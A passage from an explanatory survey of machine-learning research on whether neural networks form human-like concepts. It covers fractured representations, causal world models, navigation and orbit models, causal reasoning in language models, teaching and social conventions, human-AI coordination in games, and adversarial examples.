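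Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network produced each picture, taking the position of a pixel and giving its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks behind them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave random weights to a network with an equivalent layout and trained it to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The trained network's skull looks identical to the bred one.

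Internally, the networks look very different. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display those values as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, with no left–right symmetry until the final output.

Suppose two programs draw the same symmetrical face. One has instructions for half a face and uses them twice, while the other has separate but matching instructions for each half. Changing one instruction makes the first program draw a new symmetrical face and the second draw a lopsided one. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on an evolved network and a trained network that draw the same skull, gradually changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth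 or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to limit reuse and creativity. For example, a network that has only matched the pixels of one face has no general plan of a face that it could vary to produce new ones. Similarly, if a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better one for calculus would not help it with physics. They expect the effects to be worst where training data is scarce, including at the frontier of human knowledge.

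The comparison was a hard test for gradient descent. The network was trained on every pixel of the skull, so it never had to generalise and gained nothing from using the symmetry. The evolved network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before those images looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many different skulls might produce a more unified network. They also don't blame gradient descent alone, because the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when researchers gave it a fixed target picture and no human visitors.

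Later experiments show that gradient descent can do better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when they cut the network to the same size. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

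In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped propose the hypothesis, added a second network that compresses the first one's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The first network is penalised when the reconstruction is poor, which pushes it towards regular patterns. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly were more symmetrical inside, though the results varied between runs and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

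They also tried the penalty on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often show *grokking*, meaning that they memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The best version of the penalty cut the typical training needed to solve new problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000. This is good evidence that orderly representations help a network generalise, at least on a very orderly task.

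### Are large models fractured too?

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong. GPT-4 added both correctly. It might have learned a single way of adding, or enough special cases to cover both questions, and we can't tell which from its answers. A few failures by older models are also weak evidence of fracture, since a model can get a question wrong for many other reasons.

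More direct tests have given mixed results. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked how language models learned individual facts, such as the capital of France. A model that had learned a fact for one task often couldn't use it in another, and the researchers found different weights encoding the same fact for different tasks. This is close to what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture.

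In other cases, networks do reuse what they have learned. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small transformer uses the same circuit for modular addition whether a prompt contains numbers or variables that stand for them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used artificial data made from parts that a network could represent either separately, in 10 dimensions, or jointly, in 242. The networks tended to represent them separately.

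Sheppard and colleagues also see signs of both orderly and fractured organisation in large models. Language models have orderly internal shapes for counting, colours and the days of the week, yet GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed in ways that didn't affect the prompt's meaning. They suggest that models may be well organised on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on the rest. That would reconcile much of the evidence but is still a conjecture. The skull experiment is hard to repeat with a large language model because it requires a second, well-organised network that behaves in the same way.

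Sheppard and colleagues warn that researchers who can't interpret part of a network may assume it contains a sophisticated non-human method, when it might contain only a jumble of shortcuts. The difference matters because a good method is worth learning to interpret, while a jumble may fail when conditions change. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and take a real method for a jumble. Kumar and colleagues found no hidden order in the trained skull network when they viewed its activity along different directions, but the networks that multiply had also looked disorganised until someone analysed them in terms of exponents.

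## Do networks learn causal models of the world?

A network can predict events accurately without representing which events cause which. A causal model can also predict what would happen if something were changed. This matters for robust generality because new conditions often arise when something changes the process that produced the training data.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose someone records the air pressure, a barometer's needle and the weather for 100 days:

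| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 45 days, 36 with rain | 5 days, 4 with rain |
| High pressure | 5 days, none with rain | 45 days, none with rain |

It rained on 36 of the 50 days with a low needle. A network that learned these frequencies would put the chance of rain at 72% whenever the needle was low, and nobody could do better from the needle alone. Now suppose someone opens the barometer every morning and pushes the needle down. The pressure is still low on only half the days, and it rains on 80% of those, so the chance of rain is 40%:

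P(rain | needle low) = 0.72

P(rain | *do*(needle low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40

The *do* marks an intervention, meaning that someone has set the value from outside.

More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the network's mistake, because the table fits two causal models equally well. In one, pressure moves the needle and also brings rain. In the other, the needle controls the pressure and the pressure brings rain, so pushing the needle down would raise the chance of rain to 72%. Both models predict the same observations as long as nobody interferes, but moving the needle by hand for a morning and recording whether it rains would start to distinguish them.

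### What robustness requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that an agent can cope with enough changes to its environment only if it has learned a causal model. For example, an agent might bet each day on whether it will rain, without seeing any weather instruments. Someone may interfere with the weather, and tells the agent how. Each change sets or shifts a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and the person can also choose between such changes at random. If the agent bets optimally under all of them, its policy (the rule that turns its information into bets) determines the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. This model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, even for variables that the agent never observes.

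The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an experimenter forces the day to be dry with probability *r*, and otherwise forces the pressure low. The chance of rain is then 0.8 × (1 − *r*), so the agent should stop betting on rain once *r* passes 0.375. An observer who sees the switch at that point can calculate the 0.8 chance of rain at low pressure. Pushing the needle down reveals the direction of causation. If pressure moves the needle, the chance of rain is 40% and the agent should bet against it, but if the needle moves pressure, the chance is 72% and the agent should bet on rain.

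The theorem assumes that each variable takes finitely many values, that the list of variables includes all common causes, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment (just as a bet doesn't affect the weather), and that the best decision depends on conditions. It holds for almost all such environments; the exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a change makes no difference to the average payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policy determines an approximate model that may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes. A later extension, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), covers decisions that do affect the environment.

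The training data must therefore contain enough information to identify the causal structure. A system that had only the weather table could not be guaranteed to adapt, however long it trained, unless the right assumptions were built in. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge their risks well without relearning by trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

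The premise is demanding because the agent must make good decisions under every local change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. This seems reasonable, but their theorem doesn't establish how much of the model the agent would have learned.

### What general competence requires

A second theorem keeps the world fixed and varies the goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*, there are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ)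 times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps, its model's error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. If it does equally well on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to do this well on long goals, although it can remain ignorant of rare events.

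The observer extracts the model by offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which it chooses. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30% of the time, and the agent will push it ten times. The agent should prefer the goal "opens more than twice" to "opens at most twice", but "opens at most three times" to "opens more than three times". From these choices, the observer can infer that the agent's model puts the probability near 0.3.

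The theorem doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the environment's transition probabilities. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

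Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed world. For example, an agent could know how tomorrow's air pressure and barometer reading depend on today's, and on its own actions, without knowing whether pressure moves the needle or the needle moves pressure. That gap wouldn't affect the agent's performance until someone tampered with the barometer.

Neither theorem implies that the agent's model is in human terms. Both concern information an outsider could extract from the agent's behaviour, using variables or states the outsider chose. The agent might have no separate internal map, or might have one but not plan with it, and it might divide the world into quantities nobody has named. As with the translations that natural latents guarantee, the information could be present in a form that is very hard to read. Both results also assume that the agent is competent,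 so they don't establish whether any particular network has learned a causal model.

### Good directions, bad map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether networks that give good directions in Manhattan have learned its street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned taxi journeys into sequences such as "north, north-east, east", each preceded by the origin and destination, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

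Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. The first model found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But legality is a weak test. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, a program with no information about the board can pick any of the seven columns at random and almost always make a legal move, because the columns take so long to fill.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a harder test, which checks whether a model allows the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, as it should when the destination is also the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The map implied by the third model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional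 errors didn't seem to explain the result.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the models and reached a different conclusion. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they found that the random-walk model contains a highly accurate map. They could read the taxi's position from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and recover where a street leads for 89% of legal moves. They also edited the activity to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection near its goal. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

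According to Beckmann and colleagues, this model makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in superposition, and the signal for the correct one weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. Strengthening the correct signal raised the score on the same-position test from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on journeys with forced detours from 63% to 72%. The remaining failures show that a model can have a map without using it reliably.

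The other two models come out much worse on both kinds of evidence:

| Training routes | Same-position score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The first three columns of results are from Vafa and colleagues and the last is from Beckmann and colleagues. The original criticism holds for the models trained on sensible routes, but not for the random-walk model, whose tangled map became the best-known result. The random-walk model had more training data, which could account for some of the difference. But the model trained on altered shortest routes was the same size as the random-walk model and saw 1.7 billion tokens, and its map was hardly better than that of the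 model that saw 120 million. The content of the data seems to have mattered more than the amount. Random routes show what happens after turns that no sensible driver would make, which is close to experimenting on the city.

The random-walk model's map is accurate but organized in an unfamiliar way. The model represents intersections as similar mainly when they allow the same moves, and only more weakly when they are near each other. A person studying a street map would probably group places by neighbourhood. The model's grouping may be more useful to a driver who sometimes gets lost, because when the driver confuses two similar intersections, a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

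### Orbits without gravity?

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained those paths by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could also get from the paths to the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

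Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics, a little extra training should be enough for it to predict forces. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. After further training on forces in thousands of solar systems, they searched for a short formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

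In the same study, networks trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed the wrong board, but one with exactly the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took this to mean that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves instead of modeling the board itself. The taxi model shows that a network can do both.

Two 2026 studies dispute what the orbit result means. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout of its activity. In solar systems unlike the training data, the readout's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully retrained network and 0.45 for a readout of the raw positions. Retraining had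 weakened the network's representations of speed and distance, perhaps because the new examples all had a sun of the same mass.

This is good evidence that the original network contained information about force. It doesn't show that the network used that information or would apply it to a new problem, which was the point of the original test. But it means that a network's failure to apply knowledge to a new problem is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

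Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting embedding, so the network had to learn that bin 3,001 is next to bin 3,002. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

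What their network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with only two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so the better predictor was the one that encoded Kepler's description more fully than Newton's.

The success with two positions is less surprising than it may seem, because a planet's next position after a short interval is roughly a straight-line continuation of its last two plus a correction proportional to the force. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force. The simulations also kept the sun's mass fixed, so they didn't test the role of mass in Newton's law. Still, the experiment shows that one architecture can learn either description, and that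 both can be recognisably human. The orbit result doesn't contradict the DeepMind theorems, because the network only predicts the next position. It has no goals, and its predictions never have to account for someone moving a planet.

### Judging causes

Language models can also reason about causes described to them, which allows a direct comparison with people. A standard problem has two independent causes of one effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time, and either is enough to produce the effect. If the effect has occurred, the probability that the first cause is present is two thirds. Someone who then learns that the second cause is present should lower this to a half, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do it less than they should.

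*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) gave four language models problems that undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o explained away most strongly and Claude 3 did so at least partly. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not, and may have relied on association alone. A larger comparison, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found explaining away in 27 of 30 models. In 24 of them it was stronger than in people, whose average was about zero.

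*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) confirms that most models follow the formal rules more closely than people do. People also tend to treat the two causes as related even when the problem implies that they are independent, and they allow more for causes that the problem doesn't mention. Some of this may be sensible, since causes outside the laboratory often occur together and descriptions are rarely complete. Abstract wording or irrelevant detail easily changed the answers of older and smaller models, but hardly changed those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

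In this narrow setting, machines follow the standard rules of causal reasoning more closely than people do, although they learned largely from human text. The problems all have the same two-cause structure and supply the causal model in advance, so they test how well someone reasons with a causal model rather than whether they can discover one.

### Copying and trying

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models pass on what people already know, through a sophisticated form of imitation, while children also discover new things by acting on the world. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes experiments in which young children worked out an unfamiliar causal structure from a handful of observations, including the results of their own tests, and applied it in new situations. They could learn which objects had an effect and also what kind of rule to expect, such as whether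 a machine needs one object or two together. Language models, models that combine language and images, and systems trained by reinforcement learning all struggled with such tasks.

The weather table shows why the contrast matters. A model that imitated people who only watch barometers would never learn what happens when someone pushes the needle. But text includes reports of many experiments, so a model can learn from interventions that other people made. This helps less with a machine that nobody has written about.

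The 2023 results no longer describe what AI can do. Current agents run programs, see what happens and revise their guesses, and the best now do well on interactive reasoning tests whose rules they have to discover by acting. Reinforcement learning also trains them on the consequences of their own choices, but earlier systems that could act still struggled, so acting is not enough by itself. Two separate questions are whether agents can learn from as few trials as a child and where the resulting causal model is stored. An agent that writes down its hypotheses and tests them in code may leave a model that people can read, while one that has learned the same structure in its weights may not.

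## What do human concepts owe to social life, and do machines share it?

People learn many of their concepts from other people and use them to communicate, and both of these shape the concepts. Words have to be useful to a listener, and learners usually assume that a teacher chose examples to help them. That assumption is a social prior, which is an assumption about other people's minds, aims or conventions that a learner brings to new evidence.

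### Words that a listener can use

The best-studied case is colour. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat naming as a game. A speaker has one of 330 colour chips in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out which colour the speaker meant. A good language has to balance simplicity against detail, as any good set of concepts does, and its score is

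complexity − β × accuracy

As in Shani and colleagues' score, complexity is measured in bits, β is a weight, and a lower score is better. Accuracy replaces distortion and measures how much the listener learns about the colour from the word.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies with artificial languages that have the best possible scores. All the real languages came close to the limit. For each real language, adjusting β alone produced an artificial language that divided up the colours in much the same way. On languages not used in the fitting, the average mismatch was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for an earlier approach that measured complexity by counting common colour words. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the analysis to names for animals and man-made objects.

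This doesn't prove that communication caused the efficiency. A solitary mind with limited memory would also have reason to use a few broad categories. The model also assumes human eyesight, since it measures the difference between colours using a standard map of human colour perception. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) tested the cause more directly with neural networks in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. Networks that learned colour names from earlier generations and also used them to communicate ended up with efficient, human-like systems. Neither learning across generations nor communication produced this result as clearly by itself. Machines can therefore acquire human-like categories from social pressures, but only if someone trains them under those pressures. Training an image classifier on labelled photographs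 doesn't do this, although the labels come from a language that people shaped by talking.

### Examples chosen to help

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model how people learn from a teacher. Two rules depend on each other:

P(teacher picks example | concept) ∝ P(learner infers concept | example)

P(learner infers concept | example) ∝ P(teacher picks example | concept) × P(concept)

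The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner takes this into account. One solves the equations by first assuming that the teacher picks true examples at random, then applying the two rules in turn until the answers stop changing.

In a version of their simplest example, a foreign word covers one or more neighbouring shades of blue, out of light, medium and dark. It has six possible meanings: any one shade, light and medium, medium and dark, or all three. A teacher shows two shades and says whether the word applies to each. If the word applies to light but not to dark, it could mean "light" or "light and medium". To a learner who thinks the teacher picked the shades at random, the two meanings are equally likely.

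But a teacher who meant "light" could have made the learner certain by showing that the word applies to light but not to medium, or that it applies to neither medium nor dark. The example actually shown leaves a probability of ½, so this teacher would pick it 20% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time. For "light and medium", each of the three true examples leaves a probability of ½, so a teacher who meant that would pick each a third of the time. The probability of "light and medium" is now (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5), or 62.5%. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 69%, and further rounds bring it as close to 100% as we like.

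The benefit comes partly from better examples and partly from knowing that they are better. Averaged over the six meanings, a single example gives these results once the reasoning has run its course:

| How the example was chosen | What the learner assumes | Average probability given to the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Random choice | 67% |
| By a helpful teacher | Random choice | 75% |
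| By a helpful teacher | Helpful teacher | 83% |

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking two points. After allowing for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band nearest its edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

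The assumption can also mislead. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy in one container and then, in full view, hid it in another. Ten-month-old infants often kept searching the first container, but they made this mistake less often when the adult didn't make eye contact or call them by name, as people normally do when teaching. When the adult did give these signals, the infants may have taken the repeated hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

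Most learning algorithms treat their examples as random draws, which may partly explain why the wolf detector learned to detect snow. A child who hears "wolf" while someone points at a photograph can assume that the speaker means the animal, because a person who wanted to teach "snow" would have picked a different picture. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) built this kind of assumption into an existing algorithm that learns patterns in strings of text from examples people chose. That was only a proof of concept, and the assumption would be a poor one for data that nobody chose for teaching.

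### Conventions that outsiders can't follow

Some machines learn to cooperate without human examples through self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. AlphaZero learned chess this way, but a person's mistakes affect the machine differently in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the machine would get 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when a person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it would get 8 points with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the person makes a mistake.

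Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair of self-play agents that might learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This works very well for the pair, but other partners wouldn't know it. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a leading self-play agent averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starts. Other-play discourages arbitrary codes by randomly swapping equivalent things, such as the colours, between partners during training. People scored significantly higher with an other-play agent than with the self-play one.

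People's hints also mean more than their literal content, but other people can usually work out the rest by asking why someone would give that hint now. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a study with 246 completed surveys in which people played Hanabi with an agent. Among those whose agent was designed around such implied meanings, 41% thought their partner was human, compared with 24% of those whose agent lacked this design.

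The same problem appears in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Carroll and colleagues found that, in a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents tended to move in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. With 60 human players, an agent trained alongside a model of human play scored significantly higher than self-play agents. The difference was smaller than in simulations, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents. In *PopGen* (2026), self-play agents averaged 134 points with their training partners and 63 with unfamiliar ones, but scores varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

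Agents work better with people when they have trained with more varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and kept a copy of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies. Paired with a model of human play, it delivered 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained only with expert partners delivered 4.7. So the agent needed experience of clumsy partners as well as of different conventions. In games with 114 people, it scored higher than the alternatives, and people preferred it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one kitchen, people scored slightly higher with an agent called CoMeDi than with an expert human partner.

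These agents had learned to cooperate only in kitchens they knew. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods in 100 new kitchens, and both scored zero. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent by self-play in a huge range of kitchens. Arbitrary routines such as "go to the third square and press the button" don't transfer between kitchens, so the agent had to learn something more general. When it played with 80 people in kitchens that were new to it, this agent scored higher than the method of Strouse and colleagues but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated it a better partner than E3T, and it got in their way less. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of Hanabi, similarly found that the team's score only weakly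 predicted how much people liked the AI.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also trained the agent to predict what the game would look like a moment later, which requires predicting some of what the partner will do next. Playing with 73 people in two unfamiliar kitchens, the agent scored higher than five other methods, which did not include E3T. Its internal activity carried information about its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it tended to drop its onion in the nearest pot and leave the partner to finish filling it. With a novice, it was more likely to go to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The agent learned this rule without anyone programming it, but people can easily understand it.

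Agents based on language models may have an advantage in coordinating with new partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) studied agents that write a program to play a newer version of Overcooked. One set of instructions told them to maximise only their self-play score, yet the study concludes that the agents can coordinate with partners they have never met. This may be because separate copies of a language model have learned the same human habits from text, so they make similar choices where self-play would produce arbitrary ones. If so, people might also find such programs easier to work with, but tests that pair agents with one another can't establish that. The choice of game also matters. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original Overcooked does not adequately test coordination with new partners.

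### Learning about people from text

People often merge three claims when they discuss how "human" language models are. A model might predict what people will think or do. It might also arrive at those predictions by reasoning as people do. And it might have human social motives, such as a wish to be liked or a concern for someone's feelings. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a good poker player who wants an opponent to lose can still predict what the opponent will do, by calculating odds that the opponent never considers.

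Theory-of-mind tests ask whether someone can keep track of what other people know, believe and want. In a typical story, a person finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn. The test-taker should say that the person expects chocolate. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a range of such tests to people and to models in the GPT and LLaMA2 families. The models could match people on most of the tests. Where GPT did badly, Strachan and colleagues found that it was reluctant to commit to a conclusion, rather than failing to make the inference.

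Models might pass because the stories resemble ones in their training data. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to some standard stories, such as making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often gave the answer to the original story. To guard against this, a later study of 40 tasks counted a task as solved only if the model got all eight versions of it right, including some in which the person's belief was true. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and a 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. These models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can't do. Success on harder variations is better evidence that a model can predict beliefs in unfamiliar situations. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model works out beliefs the way a person does, and the tests don't measure motives.

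*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, according to heise online, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. Binz and colleagues also report that it could predict choices when the cover story or task structure changed, and in entirely new domains. This is strong evidence that a single model can predict people's choices in many kinds of experiment.

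Binz and colleagues have a more ambitious hope, that Centaur can guide theories of how people think. They point out that the extra training made the model's internal activity more like human brain activity. But a model can show such a match and still process information very differently, as happened with the networks whose metamers people couldn't recognise. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than any person can, which suggests that it lacks the limits that shape human thought. In Whalen's article *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, Binz agrees that other researchers need to validate the model. Whalen also notes that its data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western societies, so its success may not extend to everyone else.

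Centaur can help researchers explain human choices even if its own way of predicting them is completely non-human. Binz and colleagues had another language model propose a simple strategy to explain how people chose between two products with different ratings. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the strategy got wrong, and used these to improve the strategy. The revised strategy predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and people could understand it.

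Centaur's predictions and the theory-of-mind tests are not evidence of human social motives. Good teamwork in Overcooked doesn't require such motives either, because the game gives both players the same points. Their absence shows when a person wants something that the points don't reward. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup is the quickest way to score, but a person who dislikes onions sets out to make tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues has only worked with onion-cooking partners, and it ruins the person's soup. With better prediction, the agent would anticipate that the person is about to fetch another tomato, but it would have no reason to help unless its training had also rewarded it for serving what its partner wanted.

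## Do non-human abstractions hold up outside the training conditions?

Agents that cooked well in familiar kitchens scored zero in new ones, and two of the networks that gave good directions in Manhattan failed after forced detours. Such failures don't show that a machine's abstractions were non-human, since human concepts can fail too. To find out whether non-human abstractions are especially fragile, we need cases where researchers know roughly what a machine relies on and can change the conditions.

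### Useful patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. A change too small for people to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors can come from patterns that really distinguish cats from dogs but that people can't perceive. Earlier explanations mostly treated such errors as quirks of the network or statistical accidents in its training data.

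They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Then

usefulness = average of *y* × *f*(*x*)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest possible *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)

where δ can be any change below some fixed size. Suppose that ear shape gives +1 for 90% of dogs and −1 for 90% of cats, and the opposite for the rest. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. No invisible change can turn a dog's ear into a cat's, so its robust usefulness is also 0.8. A faint pattern in the pixels might be just as good a guide in ordinary photographs, but if an invisible change can always reverse it, its robust usefulness is −1. Ilyas and colleagues call this a *non-robust feature*. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it gives a network no reason to prefer ears.

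To test whether such features exist, they altered each training photograph very slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then gave it that class as its new label. A picture that was plainly a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on nothing but these pictures, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a simplified version of ImageNet:

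| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled a cat and every cat a ship, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 43.7% means that the network learned a good deal from patterns people can't see, and that the same patterns occur in ordinary photographs. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because a little visible information can leak into the random version.

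Ilyas and colleagues also made pictures that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network resisted attacks fairly well, although its training included none. A network trained on pictures made in the same way from an ordinary network had almost no resistance. The fragility therefore comes partly from the data, not just from the training method.

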